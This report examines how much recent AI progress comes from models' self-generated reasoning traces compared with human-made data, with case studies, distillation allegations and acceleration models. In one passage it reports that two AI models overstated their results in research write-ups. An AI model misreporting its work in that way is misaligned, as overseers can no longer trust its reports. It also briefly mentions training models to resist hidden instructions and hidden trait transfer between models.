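Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes a model that Microsoft built without distilling any other company's model. The model is a mixture of experts with 1 trillion parameters, about 35 billion of them active for each token.

Pre-training covered 30 trillion tokens, more than half of them code. Mid-training added 3.55 trillion from the same collection. Microsoft AI added no synthetic text, used no open training datasets, and tried to find and remove AI-written pages. Language models helped clean the collection but could only keep or delete passages. Some AI-written text probably remains, because the web pages run to September 2025, nearly three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

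A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. By that rule, the training so far took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the 10²⁶ that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish gave as an upper limit for most Claude models of 2026.

The developers started RL from a model that had seen no reasoning traces, apart from any left in the web text. They used DeepSeek's R1-Zero prompt template to get it started on STEM problems. The model first attempted each problem 16 times, and the developers kept the problem only if 1 to 12 attempts succeeded. It then wrote a full group of 128 attempts, and the problem stayed in training only if 10% to 80% of those succeeded. DeepSeek had used 16 attempts per problem. With 128, the model can learn from harder problems, because even a 10% success rate gives it about 13 successful attempts to compare with the rest.

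As in other RL runs, generating attempts took most of the compute. In the largest RL job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips (84%) generated attempts and the other 768 updated the model. Microsoft AI describes the improvement as log-linear over thousands of updates, which normally means that each doubling of updates adds about the same number of points. Each further equal gain therefore takes more of the model's own attempts.

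### Who made the problems

The recipe depends on more than 5 million STEM problems with checkable answers, which Microsoft AI assembled from textbooks, academic papers, forums, competition archives and commercial suppliers, so people had written most of the original material. About 59% of the problems are in maths, and the hardest portion contains more than 550,000.

Language models did much of the work of preparing the training data. They marked the questions and answers in scanned books and matched each exercise to its solution, which might be in an appendix. They also rewrote proofs and multiple-choice questions as questions with one checkable answer. The developers ran each rewrite three times and dropped the problem if the versions disagreed.

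Four groups of solver models, ranked by ability, then attempted each problem several times, and their success rates determined its difficulty rating. When even the strongest solvers rarely matched the book's answer, a judge model compared that answer with the solvers' most common one, without knowing which was which. If the judge chose the solvers' answer, the developers discarded the problem because the book's answer was probably wrong.

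The developers built the programming tasks in a similar way, starting with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub and ending with 265,617 working tasks from 94,044 projects. People had written the code, the fixes and the tests. An AI agent built the environment in which each task runs, and another rewrote unclear task descriptions. Models also generated 130,000 tasks for practising with software tools.

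Other models therefore influenced which problems MAI-Thinking-1 practised on and which answers counted as correct, although it didn't imitate their reasoning. This is much weaker help than a teacher's traces provide, but it still matters for attribution because a better solver or judge yields a better set of problems, which can benefit even a recipe with no distillation.

The human share is also hard to isolate. Millions of people wrote textbooks and software without intending to train a model, and the supply of such material would be hard to expand quickly. The pipeline that turns it into problems is mostly automatic, so it can improve as models do.

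### Self-distillation in practice

Microsoft AI used self-distillation to keep long RL runs going. The developers saved attempts the model had written during RL, fine-tuned a mid-trained checkpoint on them, and resumed RL from the fine-tuned model.

They did this partly to recover from training collapses. In early runs, the software that generated attempts and the software that updated the model gave slightly different numbers, and these differences sometimes accumulated until the model collapsed. Going back to an earlier saved copy often didn't help, because the damage had entered the weights long before the scores fell. The text that the model had written was unaffected, so a fresh checkpoint could learn from it.

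The developers also used self-distillation to carry progress over to new base models. Whenever a better pre-trained or mid-trained model became available, they trained it on traces from the previous RL run, so it didn't have to learn to reason from scratch. No other published recipe comes as close to the trace loop that Gwern described.

The developers varied the set of stored traces to find out what mattered:

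- About a million traces were enough to match the model that had written them. Much larger sets added little and risked leaving the model less room to explore when RL resumed.
- Including traces that ended in wrong answers made little difference.
- Traces from very early in the RL run made the new model noticeably worse, and it needed many updates to recover.
- Traces from only the final checkpoint gave weaker results once RL resumed than traces from a range of strong checkpoints.
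- For a fixed number of tokens, covering more problems was better than including more traces per problem.
- Choosing traces at random was better than choosing the shortest.

The last result is some evidence against one detail of Gwern's account, in which the developer cuts the dead ends out of reasoning traces and trains the next model on the shortened versions. It isn't a direct test, because picking short traces is different from editing long ones.

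The result on wrong answers agrees with what Guha and colleagues found for a strong teacher's traces, but Costello and colleagues found the opposite for a small model learning from its own solutions. A plausible explanation is that a strong model's failed attempts still contain mostly sound steps, while a weak model's don't.

Self-distillation also produced the final model, MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft AI first trained three specialists with RL, one for STEM problems, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then used SFT to combine their traces in this model, with STEM and contest coding making up 89% of the tokens, and finished with a light round of RL for safety and style. Most of what the specialists learned through RL reached the final model by imitation, so measuring gains only over its last training stages would attribute to SFT gains that came from RL.

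The finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 (95.6%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (99.8%). On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, it scored 52.8% to Opus 4.6's 53.4%. The gap was much wider on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, where it scored 46.0% to Opus 4.6's 65.4%, but it had no training aimed at such tasks. A developer can evidently come close to leading models on maths and some coding tests without using another company's traces.

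### Whether stored traces add anything

A simple reading of these results is that RL produces the gains and stored traces only preserve them. Much of the evidence fits. Training on a million traces brought a fresh checkpoint up to the level of the model that generated them, and more traces improved it little. DeepSeek's compute use also fits, since it used 5,000 GPU-hours to create its SFT data and about 142,000 to train R1-Zero and R1.

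The choice of traces affected how much the model gained from RL afterwards. Traces from the final checkpoint alone led to a worse result later, which Microsoft AI suggests was because they lacked variety. Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured the same loss of variety after RL in a small model. A model trained on stored traces can therefore keep its score but lose some of its capacity to improve.

Preserving a gain with stored traces can also save a lot of compute, because without them every new base model would have to repeat the RL of the one before. A developer could measure the saving by restarting RL on the new base model without stored traces and counting the updates it takes to catch up. Microsoft AI's comparisons don't measure this, because they vary which traces go into the set.

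The distinction helps show where the trace loop's gains come from, though it doesn't change how much of the progress comes from the model and how much from people. If imitation mostly returns a new model to the old one's level, the gains in each round come from the next stretch of RL. Those gains depend on harder problems, more compute and better base models, as well as on the model's attempts.

### Magistral

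The French developer Mistral described its first reasoning models in *Magistral* (2025). It trained Magistral Medium with RL alone, starting from its general model Mistral Medium 3 and without traces from existing reasoning models. Mistral reports a gain of nearly 50% (apparently percentage points) on the 2024 AIME, and a score of 90% with majority voting. This is a second case of RL working at scale without traces to imitate, although Mistral Medium 3 was already a finished assistant, not a raw base model.

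Mistral started with 699,000 maths problems and removed those that were incomplete or hard to check, such as proofs, which left 501,000. An older model, Mistral Large 2, then attempted each problem 16 times, and Mistral dropped the ones it never solved or solved too easily. Mistral used the remaining problems to train a 24-billion-parameter model with RL, then had that stronger model grade the entire original collection again. The final set had 38,000 problems, about 5% of the original.

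Mistral considers the second pass crucial because the weaker model would have rejected many hard but valid problems as unsolvable. The stronger model also helped find errors in the answer key. If most of its attempts agreed on an answer that differed from the key, Mistral removed the problem.

Mistral used the intermediate model only to grade problems, so its attempts never became training text. Unlike the trace loop, this way of using a better model to improve the next one's training would not show up in a count of self-generated training text. It also needed the 699,000 existing problems, since the grader could only choose among them.

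Mistral trained Magistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, on traces from Magistral Medium before running RL, so its gains come partly from a teacher at the same company. Mistral also trained a model that matched DeepSeek-R1 by distillation followed by RL, but didn't use that method for Magistral Medium. DeepSeek had compared distillation and RL as alternatives, and Mistral's result shows that they also work in sequence. A developer can therefore reach R1's level either by distilling from another model first or, as DeepSeek did, without a stronger model to learn from.

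### Olmo 3

Olmo 3's developers released its intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can compare the model before and after each training stage. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports 4.9 million GPU-hours for its synthetic data, roughly 33 times DeepSeek's total for R1-Zero and R1. The chips and the accounting differ, but generating the text clearly took a lot of compute.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used three of these checkpoints to find out what RL had changed. They were versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct saved after SFT, after preference tuning and after RL. The models added numbers of two, four or six digits, a task in which every intermediate carry is known.

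In the main experiment, Dalton had each of the three checkpoints write out its reasoning, then gave each text to all three and asked for the final answer. Which checkpoint read the reasoning made little difference, but all three answered more accurately when given the RL checkpoint's text. Dalton also looked for information about carries in the models' internal activity and found about as much after SFT as after RL.

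RL seems to have improved the model's traces more than its ability to use them, since the SFT checkpoint could benefit from a better trace as soon as it had one. This shows only a small part of the trace loop, because the better traces helped the SFT checkpoint only while it was answering, and Dalton didn't train on them.

Addition is a narrow test, and the comparison covers only answers that the models finished. The RL checkpoint often failed to stop on six-digit problems. It was the only one to do significantly better with written reasoning than without, by 6.2 points, but the difference between its gain and the SFT checkpoint's could be due to chance.

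### The four answers side by side

The compute column mixes GPU-hours, chip counts and operations, because the developers don't share a unit.

| Model | Who wrote the traces | What people supplied | Compute | What the comparisons removed or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | The model itself | At least 80,000 problems with answers or tests, the reward and the length limit | 101,000 GPU-hours | SFT before RL; size of the base model |
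| R1 | R1-Zero and an intermediate version of R1, with edits by people and DeepSeek-V3 | The same, plus rewritten traces and preference data | 46,000 more GPU-hours, including SFT data | Language reward, tested on a smaller model |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Mostly R1's intermediate version, as teacher | The choice of examples | SFT only, after 147,000 GPU-hours on the R1 models | Teacher traces, replaced with RL |
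| MAI-Thinking-1 | Its own RL specialists and their predecessors | 30 trillion tokens of text, sources for 5 million problems, preference ratings | About 7 × 10²⁴ operations before RL; up to 4,864 chips in one RL job | Age, number and variety of stored traces |
| Magistral Medium | The model itself | 699,000 maths problems, cut to 38,000; coding problems and tests | Generating attempts was a significant part | Traces from other reasoning models |
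| Olmo 3 | Models before RL; the model itself during RL | Choice of problems, without the easiest | 4.9 million GPU-hours for synthetic data | Each later stage, through released checkpoints |

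## What undisclosed recipes hide

Most leading companies publish far less about their training than DeepSeek or Microsoft AI do. To explain a gain, an outsider has to compare two released models and credit the difference to the training known to have happened between them, usually RL on the model's own attempts. If the company also used something it never mentioned, the outsider wrongly credits its effect to the known training. Most of these hidden inputs make self-generated traces look more important than they were, but at least one makes them look less important.

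### The model underneath

Epoch AI compared o3 with GPT-4o, but OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1. If so, the comparison counts GPT-4.1's improvements over GPT-4o as gains from reasoning training.

In OpenAI's figures, o3 and GPT-4o have almost the same loss, so whichever model OpenAI started from had pre-training about as good as GPT-4o's. Later training, such as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning, remains uncertain.

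Even when a base model's name is known, it can refer to several versions. Epoch AI compared o1 with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which came out two months after o1-preview, so OpenAI can't have built o1-preview on that version. On the capability index that Anthropic uses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 by 7 points and the June 2024 version by 10. An outsider who picked the older version as the base would credit reasoning training with a gain more than 40% larger.

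### Base models that had already learned from a reasoning model

DeepSeek built an early version of R1 on an older model, V2.5, and then used that early R1's output to help train V3, the base for the published R1. Comparing V3 with the published R1 therefore leaves out whatever V3 gained from the early R1's self-generated traces.

DeepSeek's scores on the 2024 AIME show how large the error could be. R1 scored 40.6 points higher than V3, which scored 23.6 points higher than the raw base model. V3's gain came from ordinary post-training and, to an unknown extent, from the early R1's traces. Assuming that DeepSeek did the distilling after pre-training, comparing V3 with R1 misses somewhere between none and nearly all of those 23.6 points.

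This error makes self-generated traces look less important than they are, and it grows with each generation. If every model since 2024 had learned from its predecessor's traces, a comparison of the two newest models would measure only the latest round. The earlier rounds would already have improved the base model, and an outsider would probably attribute that improvement to better pre-training. The upper limit of about 3.2-fold on what self-generated traces added to the first reasoning models has the same weakness, because it covers only the step from one model to the next.

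### Compute that only the teacher used

How much compute distillation saves depends on how many uses the teacher model has, which companies rarely report. DistilBERT took about 3% of its teacher's training compute, a 33-fold saving if the teacher's own training is left out. A developer who trained the teacher only to make this one student would have used 103% of the teacher's compute and saved nothing. If the teacher were used to train ten students, each student's share would be a tenth of the teacher's compute plus its own 3%, or 13%, a 7.7-fold saving.

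The same question arises on a larger scale with DeepSeek's smaller models. Dividing the 147,000 GPU-hours behind R1-Zero and R1 equally between R1 and its six distilled models would assign 21,000 to each. An outsider who counts only a smaller model's SFT run misses that share.

Leading companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The omission therefore probably affects many of the small models that look most efficient. It makes traces seem to require less compute than they did, because an outsider may credit the effect of the missing compute to good data.

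In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, saying it excludes the cost of data that DeepSeek allegedly acquired by distilling American models. They made this criticism in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*.

### Traces from rival companies

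In February 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all alleged that Chinese companies were harvesting their models' output in coordinated campaigns, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic has published the most detail, first in February and then in its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. The table shows Anthropic's counts of exchanges with Claude, where an exchange is one request and the model's response.

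| Accused developer | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | up to February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | up to February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | up to February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
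| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |

Anthropic alleges that Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into SFT data and used it to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Sun, Shi and He started from a Qwen3.5 model in TRACE, so if the allegation is true, some of the ability that RL drew out of that model may have come from Claude.

These counts don't show how much the accused companies gained. Many exchanges never became traces, since Anthropic also describes the companies using Claude to grade answers, write code and clean up data. But the volume is large enough to matter. If 1% of Alibaba's alleged exchanges became usable traces, it would have had 1.5 million, more than the roughly one million stored traces Microsoft AI needed for self-distillation.

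Anthropic also has an interest in the matter. In its February post, it argues for export controls on advanced chips and claims that its rivals' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". The three agencies go further, calling distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' development. Neither document estimates how much worse the models would be without distillation.

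The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those two models well after the first versions of R1 and V3 came out. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3. As written, the list is poor evidence about the R1 that DeepSeek described in its paper.

The most public dispute is about Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, a senior White House technology official, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a world record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

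Xia's timeline makes it very unlikely that Moonshot pre-trained K3 on Fable's output. It is weaker evidence against a late round of SFT on that output, which takes far less time. It also doesn't address whether Moonshot trained K3 on the output of older Claude models, which Anthropic had accused it in February of distilling.

*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the claim and that some credited Moonshot's technical innovations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. But by 30 September, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

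Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered an earlier accusation in June, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. In September, however, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the US allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry had replied similarly in July. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, translated that reply as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* and notes that the ministry denied the distillation while calling the practice widespread in both countries.

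If distillation between companies is that common, an outsider can't assume that an undisclosed recipe didn't use other companies' traces, wherever the developer is based. In DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2.5-32B, training on a teacher's traces beat RL by 25.6 points on AIME. Anyone who saw only the distilled model's score and assumed it came from RL would wrongly credit that gap to the model's own output.

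### What the base model had already read

Other models' text can also reach a developer without any campaign, through web pages such as those containing OpenAI answers that DeepSeek collected for V3-Base. A model trained on such pages may seem to discover a way of reasoning during RL that was already in those pages. If OpenAI trained on the same pages, an outsider would make the opposite mistake, counting text from OpenAI's own earlier models as ordinary web text when it is closer to self-generated data.

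Developers can try to filter this text out, but they can't be sure of removing its influence. In their primer on reasoning data, Li, Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a teacher model passed its traits to a student model through data that contained no meaningful sign of them.

Test problems can also leak into training data. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-Math, whose training data probably included problems from MATH-500. Its score on that benchmark improved even when it was trained with random rewards. If the model was recalling answers, much of that gain had little to do with learning from its own attempts.

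Leaked benchmark answers can also make self-generated traces look less useful than they are. If the base model can recall the answers before RL, its starting score is too high and the gain from RL looks too small. Li, Zhao and colleagues note that models with web search may also find answers during the test, which would inflate the gain from tools and longer thinking.

### Paid experts and purchased environments

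An RL environment is a simulated workplace or program in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. AI companies buy many environments from outside suppliers, along with problems and answers written by experts. According to Epoch AI, both OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions of dollars on data, including environments.

*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for compute. Some people guess that generating data takes about 20% of that compute.

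As a very rough calculation from those figures, suppose a company spends $3 billion on outside data and $30 billion on compute, and uses a fifth of the compute, or $6 billion, to generate data. Outside data is then 9% of the total and generated data is 18%. If the company spends efficiently, an input's share of the budget equals its elasticity, so 1% more generated data would yield roughly twice the gain of 1% more purchased data. But the dollar amounts are only examples within the reported ranges, and the calculation leaves out spending on the company's own staff. The 18% also covers every kind of machine-written data, including traces from other models.

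Spending may also understate how much progress depends on people. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading AI developers, told the publication Transformer that human expertise is the main bottleneck. One of the company's projects trains models to resist instructions hidden in the text they read, and designing the tasks takes experts in attacking AI systems, of whom there are few. McIntyre warned that going too fast would "just produce slop". If he is right, having a model make more attempts can't easily make up for a missing expert.

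An outsider who sees only "RL on the model's own attempts" doesn't see these purchases, so self-generated traces look more important than they were.

### Methods that people no longer design alone

Undisclosed recipes also hide AI's share of the work credited to humans, because AI now does part of the research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

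These figures measure work done, not progress made. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they may keep the hardest for themselves. Someone also has to decide which experiments are worth running.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested invention more directly by asking models to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method. The test covered only one method, but the results suggest that in 2026 people were still supplying most of the new ideas while agents did a growing share of the work of testing them.

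Faster trials could still speed up progress a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues collected several signs of how quickly this work is growing:

- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.
- Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and staff at Anthropic put it at about 4 times.
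- Models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they usually fail at complex debugging.

The productivity figures are self-reported and hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making model serving faster. OpenAI's low success rate on serving code doesn't fit that expectation well, though writing such code is a different job from optimising it.

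Another company's AI can also contribute to a method. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help develop RL environments, and that Zhipu used it to write tasks, solutions and tests and to judge model outputs. If this is true, problems and checks that look human-made came partly from a rival's model, and a search for copied traces would not reveal it.

Methods designed by AI are part of the research loop. They don't change the share of progress that comes from self-generated traces, as long as the two are counted separately. An outsider who credits these methods to people overstates the human share, while one who counts everything an AI did as "the model's own output" overstates the traces' share by including research in it.

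### What disclosure would help

Li, Zhao and colleagues found that many public reports omit compute budgets, verifier versions, checks for leaked test problems, and lineage, meaning which earlier models contributed to the data. They propose that developers report all of these with every dataset and recipe, covering compute for both training and testing and giving lineage for each individual example. For reasoning traces, developers would also report who wrote each trace, which teacher model they used and how they filtered the results. For problems, they would report the source, the base model used to rate difficulty, the number of attempts, the success rate and the date of the estimate.

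Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for totals. Their list includes:

- training compute for models released since 2024, with post-training reported too;
- spending on data;
- spending on the compute that AI models use to do research;
- the share of technical advances that AI produced.

If companies won't publish data spending, Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating part of it from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI.

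The table matches these requests with the hidden inputs. "Too high" means that an outsider would give self-generated traces more credit than they deserve.

| Hidden input | Known or alleged case | Error in the share credited to self-generated traces | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown base model | o3, from GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 | Too high if the real base was stronger than the assumed one, too low if weaker | Name and date of the base model |
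| Circular ancestry | V3, partly distilled from an early R1 | Too low | Lineage of the training data |
| Uncounted teacher compute | DistilBERT; R1's smaller models | Too high, while compute's share is too low | Compute used for teachers and for generating data |
| Rivals' traces | Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and others (alleged) | Too high | Author of each trace |
| Model-written web text | OpenAI answers in DeepSeek's web pages | Too high, unless the developer's own models wrote the text | Filters and lineage |
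| Paid experts and environments | Billions of dollars a year | Too high | Spending on data |
| Leaked test problems | Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 | Usually too high | Leak checks |
| AI-designed methods | OpenAI's research agents | None if counted separately, but the human share is too high | Share of advances that AI produced |

More of the errors are upward than downward, but the number of rows is a poor guide to their size. Circular ancestry alone could outweigh several of the others at a company that has trained each model on its predecessor's traces.

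Of the two lists, companies are more likely to publish the spending and compute totals, which reveal little about technique. The author of each trace is more sensitive, and a company that had secretly used a rival's model would have a strong reason to leave that field blank or falsify it. Outside auditors with access to training records could check it. Developers can also avoid much of the problem by training without distilling other companies' models, as Microsoft AI did with MAI-Thinking-1.

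The most useful figure here would be the compute used to generate training text, broken down by which model wrote it, but neither list explicitly includes it. Developers already have to schedule that compute, so they could probably estimate the breakdown from their logs. With that figure and a test of a version of the model trained without its own traces, an outsider could begin to replace the guesses in the table with measurements.

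## How the split changes models of accelerating AI progress

Forecasts of runaway AI progress start from measured software progress, which combines gains from models' self-generated traces with gains from methods and human-made data. A better model can speed up its successor by doing research and by writing better training text. A forecaster who adds the training-text effect to the usual estimate of the research effect counts some gains twice.

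### The research loop

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest growth model of the research loop. Once AI can do all AI research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. If algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs that produced them, that suggests the loop would accelerate, because the returns to research outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

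Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three numbers:

return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain per unit of software efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs (researchers, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers). Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and inputs each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

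They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past models, the index rose by about 6.5 points each time training compute grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency raises it by the same amount. A tenfold gain in efficiency would then add about 15 points, close to o1's lead over GPT-4o.

With those two values, the remaining number has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point of capability would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least that much.

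Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points puts the observed figure at about 9% a point, compounded. The research loop's strength is then 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.585, well short of 1.

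Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. The result also depends heavily on the rate of software progress. Ho's more recent best guess is tenfold a year, not threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1, and the loop's strength would be 1.23. Research inputs would have to grow about 3.8-fold a year to bring it back to 1. That may well have happened recently, since OpenAI's internal coding models now use far more of its research compute, but nobody outside the companies has the figures.

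Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) comes from a research nonprofit and covers a later moment, when AI has replaced every human researcher at a company. Compute stays fixed, and the amount of research labour rises in proportion to the quality of the software, *S*. The growth rate of software is then:

growth rate of *S* = constant × *S*^(*λα* − *β*)

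Here *λ* is 0.6, below 1 because doubling the number of researchers working in parallel less than doubles their output. The weight given to thinking rather than to compute for experiments is *α* = 0.5, and *β* = 0.25 measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Progress speeds up if *r* = *λα*/*β* is above 1. With these values, *r* is 1.2, and each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before.

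The estimate of *r* began with a measurement from computer vision, and Forethought then adjusted it five times:

| Step | *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency per doubling of researchers, in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Smarter models are worth more than extra copies of the old one | 2.8 |
| Post-training also improves models | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
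| Researchers can no longer develop algorithms for ever-larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 |

Only the first row comes directly from data on research inputs and results, and the other steps rest on looser evidence and judgement. Forethought gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and about a 60% chance that progress accelerates. It also estimates a 60% chance that one year would bring more than three years of AI progress, and a 20% chance that it would bring more than ten.

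The figures 0.585 and 1.2 are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength while people still do much of the research, and Forethought estimates it after people have stopped doing that work. Both count self-generated traces as part of software, and Forethought's definition explicitly includes data and fine-tuning.

### Adding a trace loop

The growth model below is this reference's own illustration, and nobody has tested it. Let *A* be the quality of training methods, *D* the useful stock of self-generated traces, *T* training compute and *C* capability:

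*C* = *A*^*a* × *D*^*d* × *T*^*t*

yearly addition to *A* = *A*^*f* × *C*^*b*

yearly addition to *D* = *C*^*e*

The exponents are elasticities, where *d* measures how much extra traces raise capability, *b* how much a better model speeds up research, *e* how much it improves the supply of traces, and *f* how much past methods help or hinder the search for new ones. Human-made problems and checks are added later.

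To find the condition for acceleration, hold compute fixed and suppose that everything grows at a steady rate. Writing *g* for a growth rate, the first equation gives:

*g*_C = *a* × *g*_A + *d* × *g*_D

*A* grows steadily only if the yearly addition grows as fast as *A* itself, so *g*_A = *f* × *g*_A + *b* × *g*_C, or *g*_A = *b* × *g*_C / (1 − *f*). For the same reason, *g*_D = *e* × *g*_C. Substituting both into the first line gives:

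*g*_C = [*ab*/(1 − *f*) + *de*] × *g*_C

The bracket is the share of any capability gain that the two loops hand back as a further gain. At exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate with no new compute. Below 1, it fades, and above 1, it accelerates. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore:

*ab*/(1 − *f*) + *de* > 1

It holds as long as *f* and *de* are each below 1, since otherwise one of the loops would accelerate on its own. The first part is the research loop, and *de* is the loop term for traces.

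Nobody has measured *d* or *e*, but past progress sets a limit on their product. Let *s* be the share of software progress that came from self-generated traces and *h* the share of all progress that came from software. Traces then account for a share *s* × *h* of all progress. If the stock of traces grew only because models got better, *de* equals that share. If it also grew because developers used more chips to write traces, better models deserve only part of the credit. So on a steady path:

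*de* ≤ *s* × *h*

Neither share can exceed 1, so on a steady path the trace loop can't sustain acceleration alone. But progress since 2024 has not been steady. Developers began with almost no reasoning traces, so the stock at first grew at an unsustainable rate, which means *s* × *h* overestimates *de*. If the stock's growth is now speeding up, *s* × *h* underestimates it. Cunningham and colleagues also derive the return to research from a steady path, so it has a similar weakness.

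### Counting the traces once

Suppose traces account for 30% of software progress and software for half of all progress, the share Forethought assumes. The loop term is then at most 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Adding it to the research loop gives 0.585 + 0.15 = 0.735, which looks like a substantial step towards 1.

That sum counts the traces twice. The 0.585 comes from a return to research of 1, which assumes research produced the whole yearly tripling of efficiency. If 30% of that improvement came from traces, the research loop shrinks to 0.7 × 0.585 = 0.41. The corrected sum is 0.41 + 0.15 = 0.56, slightly less than the original 0.585.

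The correction applies for any split:

corrected sum = (1 − *s*) × 0.585 + *s* × *h*

This is a weighted average of 0.585 and *h*. The trace loop raises the sum only if software's share of progress is greater than the strength of the research loop. The table gives the sum for several values of both shares. If software efficiency triples each year while compute grows 4.5-fold, *h* is about 0.4. Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains could be read as an *h* of 0.9.

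| Traces' share of software progress (*s*) | *h* = 0.4 | *h* = 0.5 | *h* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

Every entry is below 1 because each is a weighted average of two numbers below 1. At *h* = 0.5, raising the traces' share from 0 to 90% changes the sum by only 0.08.

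Traces also change how much AI has to help with research before progress sustains itself. With *s* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.5, the research loop has to supply the remaining 0.85, so each point of capability would have to raise research productivity by 0.85 / (0.7 × 6.5), or 19%. The double count gives 13%, which would lead a forecaster to conclude that traces lower the threshold from the original 15%, when they raise it.

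The split can decide whether progress accelerates if the research loop's strength is above 1 before the correction. With Forethought's median strength of 1.2 and *h* = 0.5, the corrected sum falls below 1 once traces account for more than about 29% of software progress. If software progress is tenfold per year, the strength is 1.23, *h* rises to about 0.6, and the threshold rises to about 36%. The published evidence doesn't show whether the true share is above or below either threshold.

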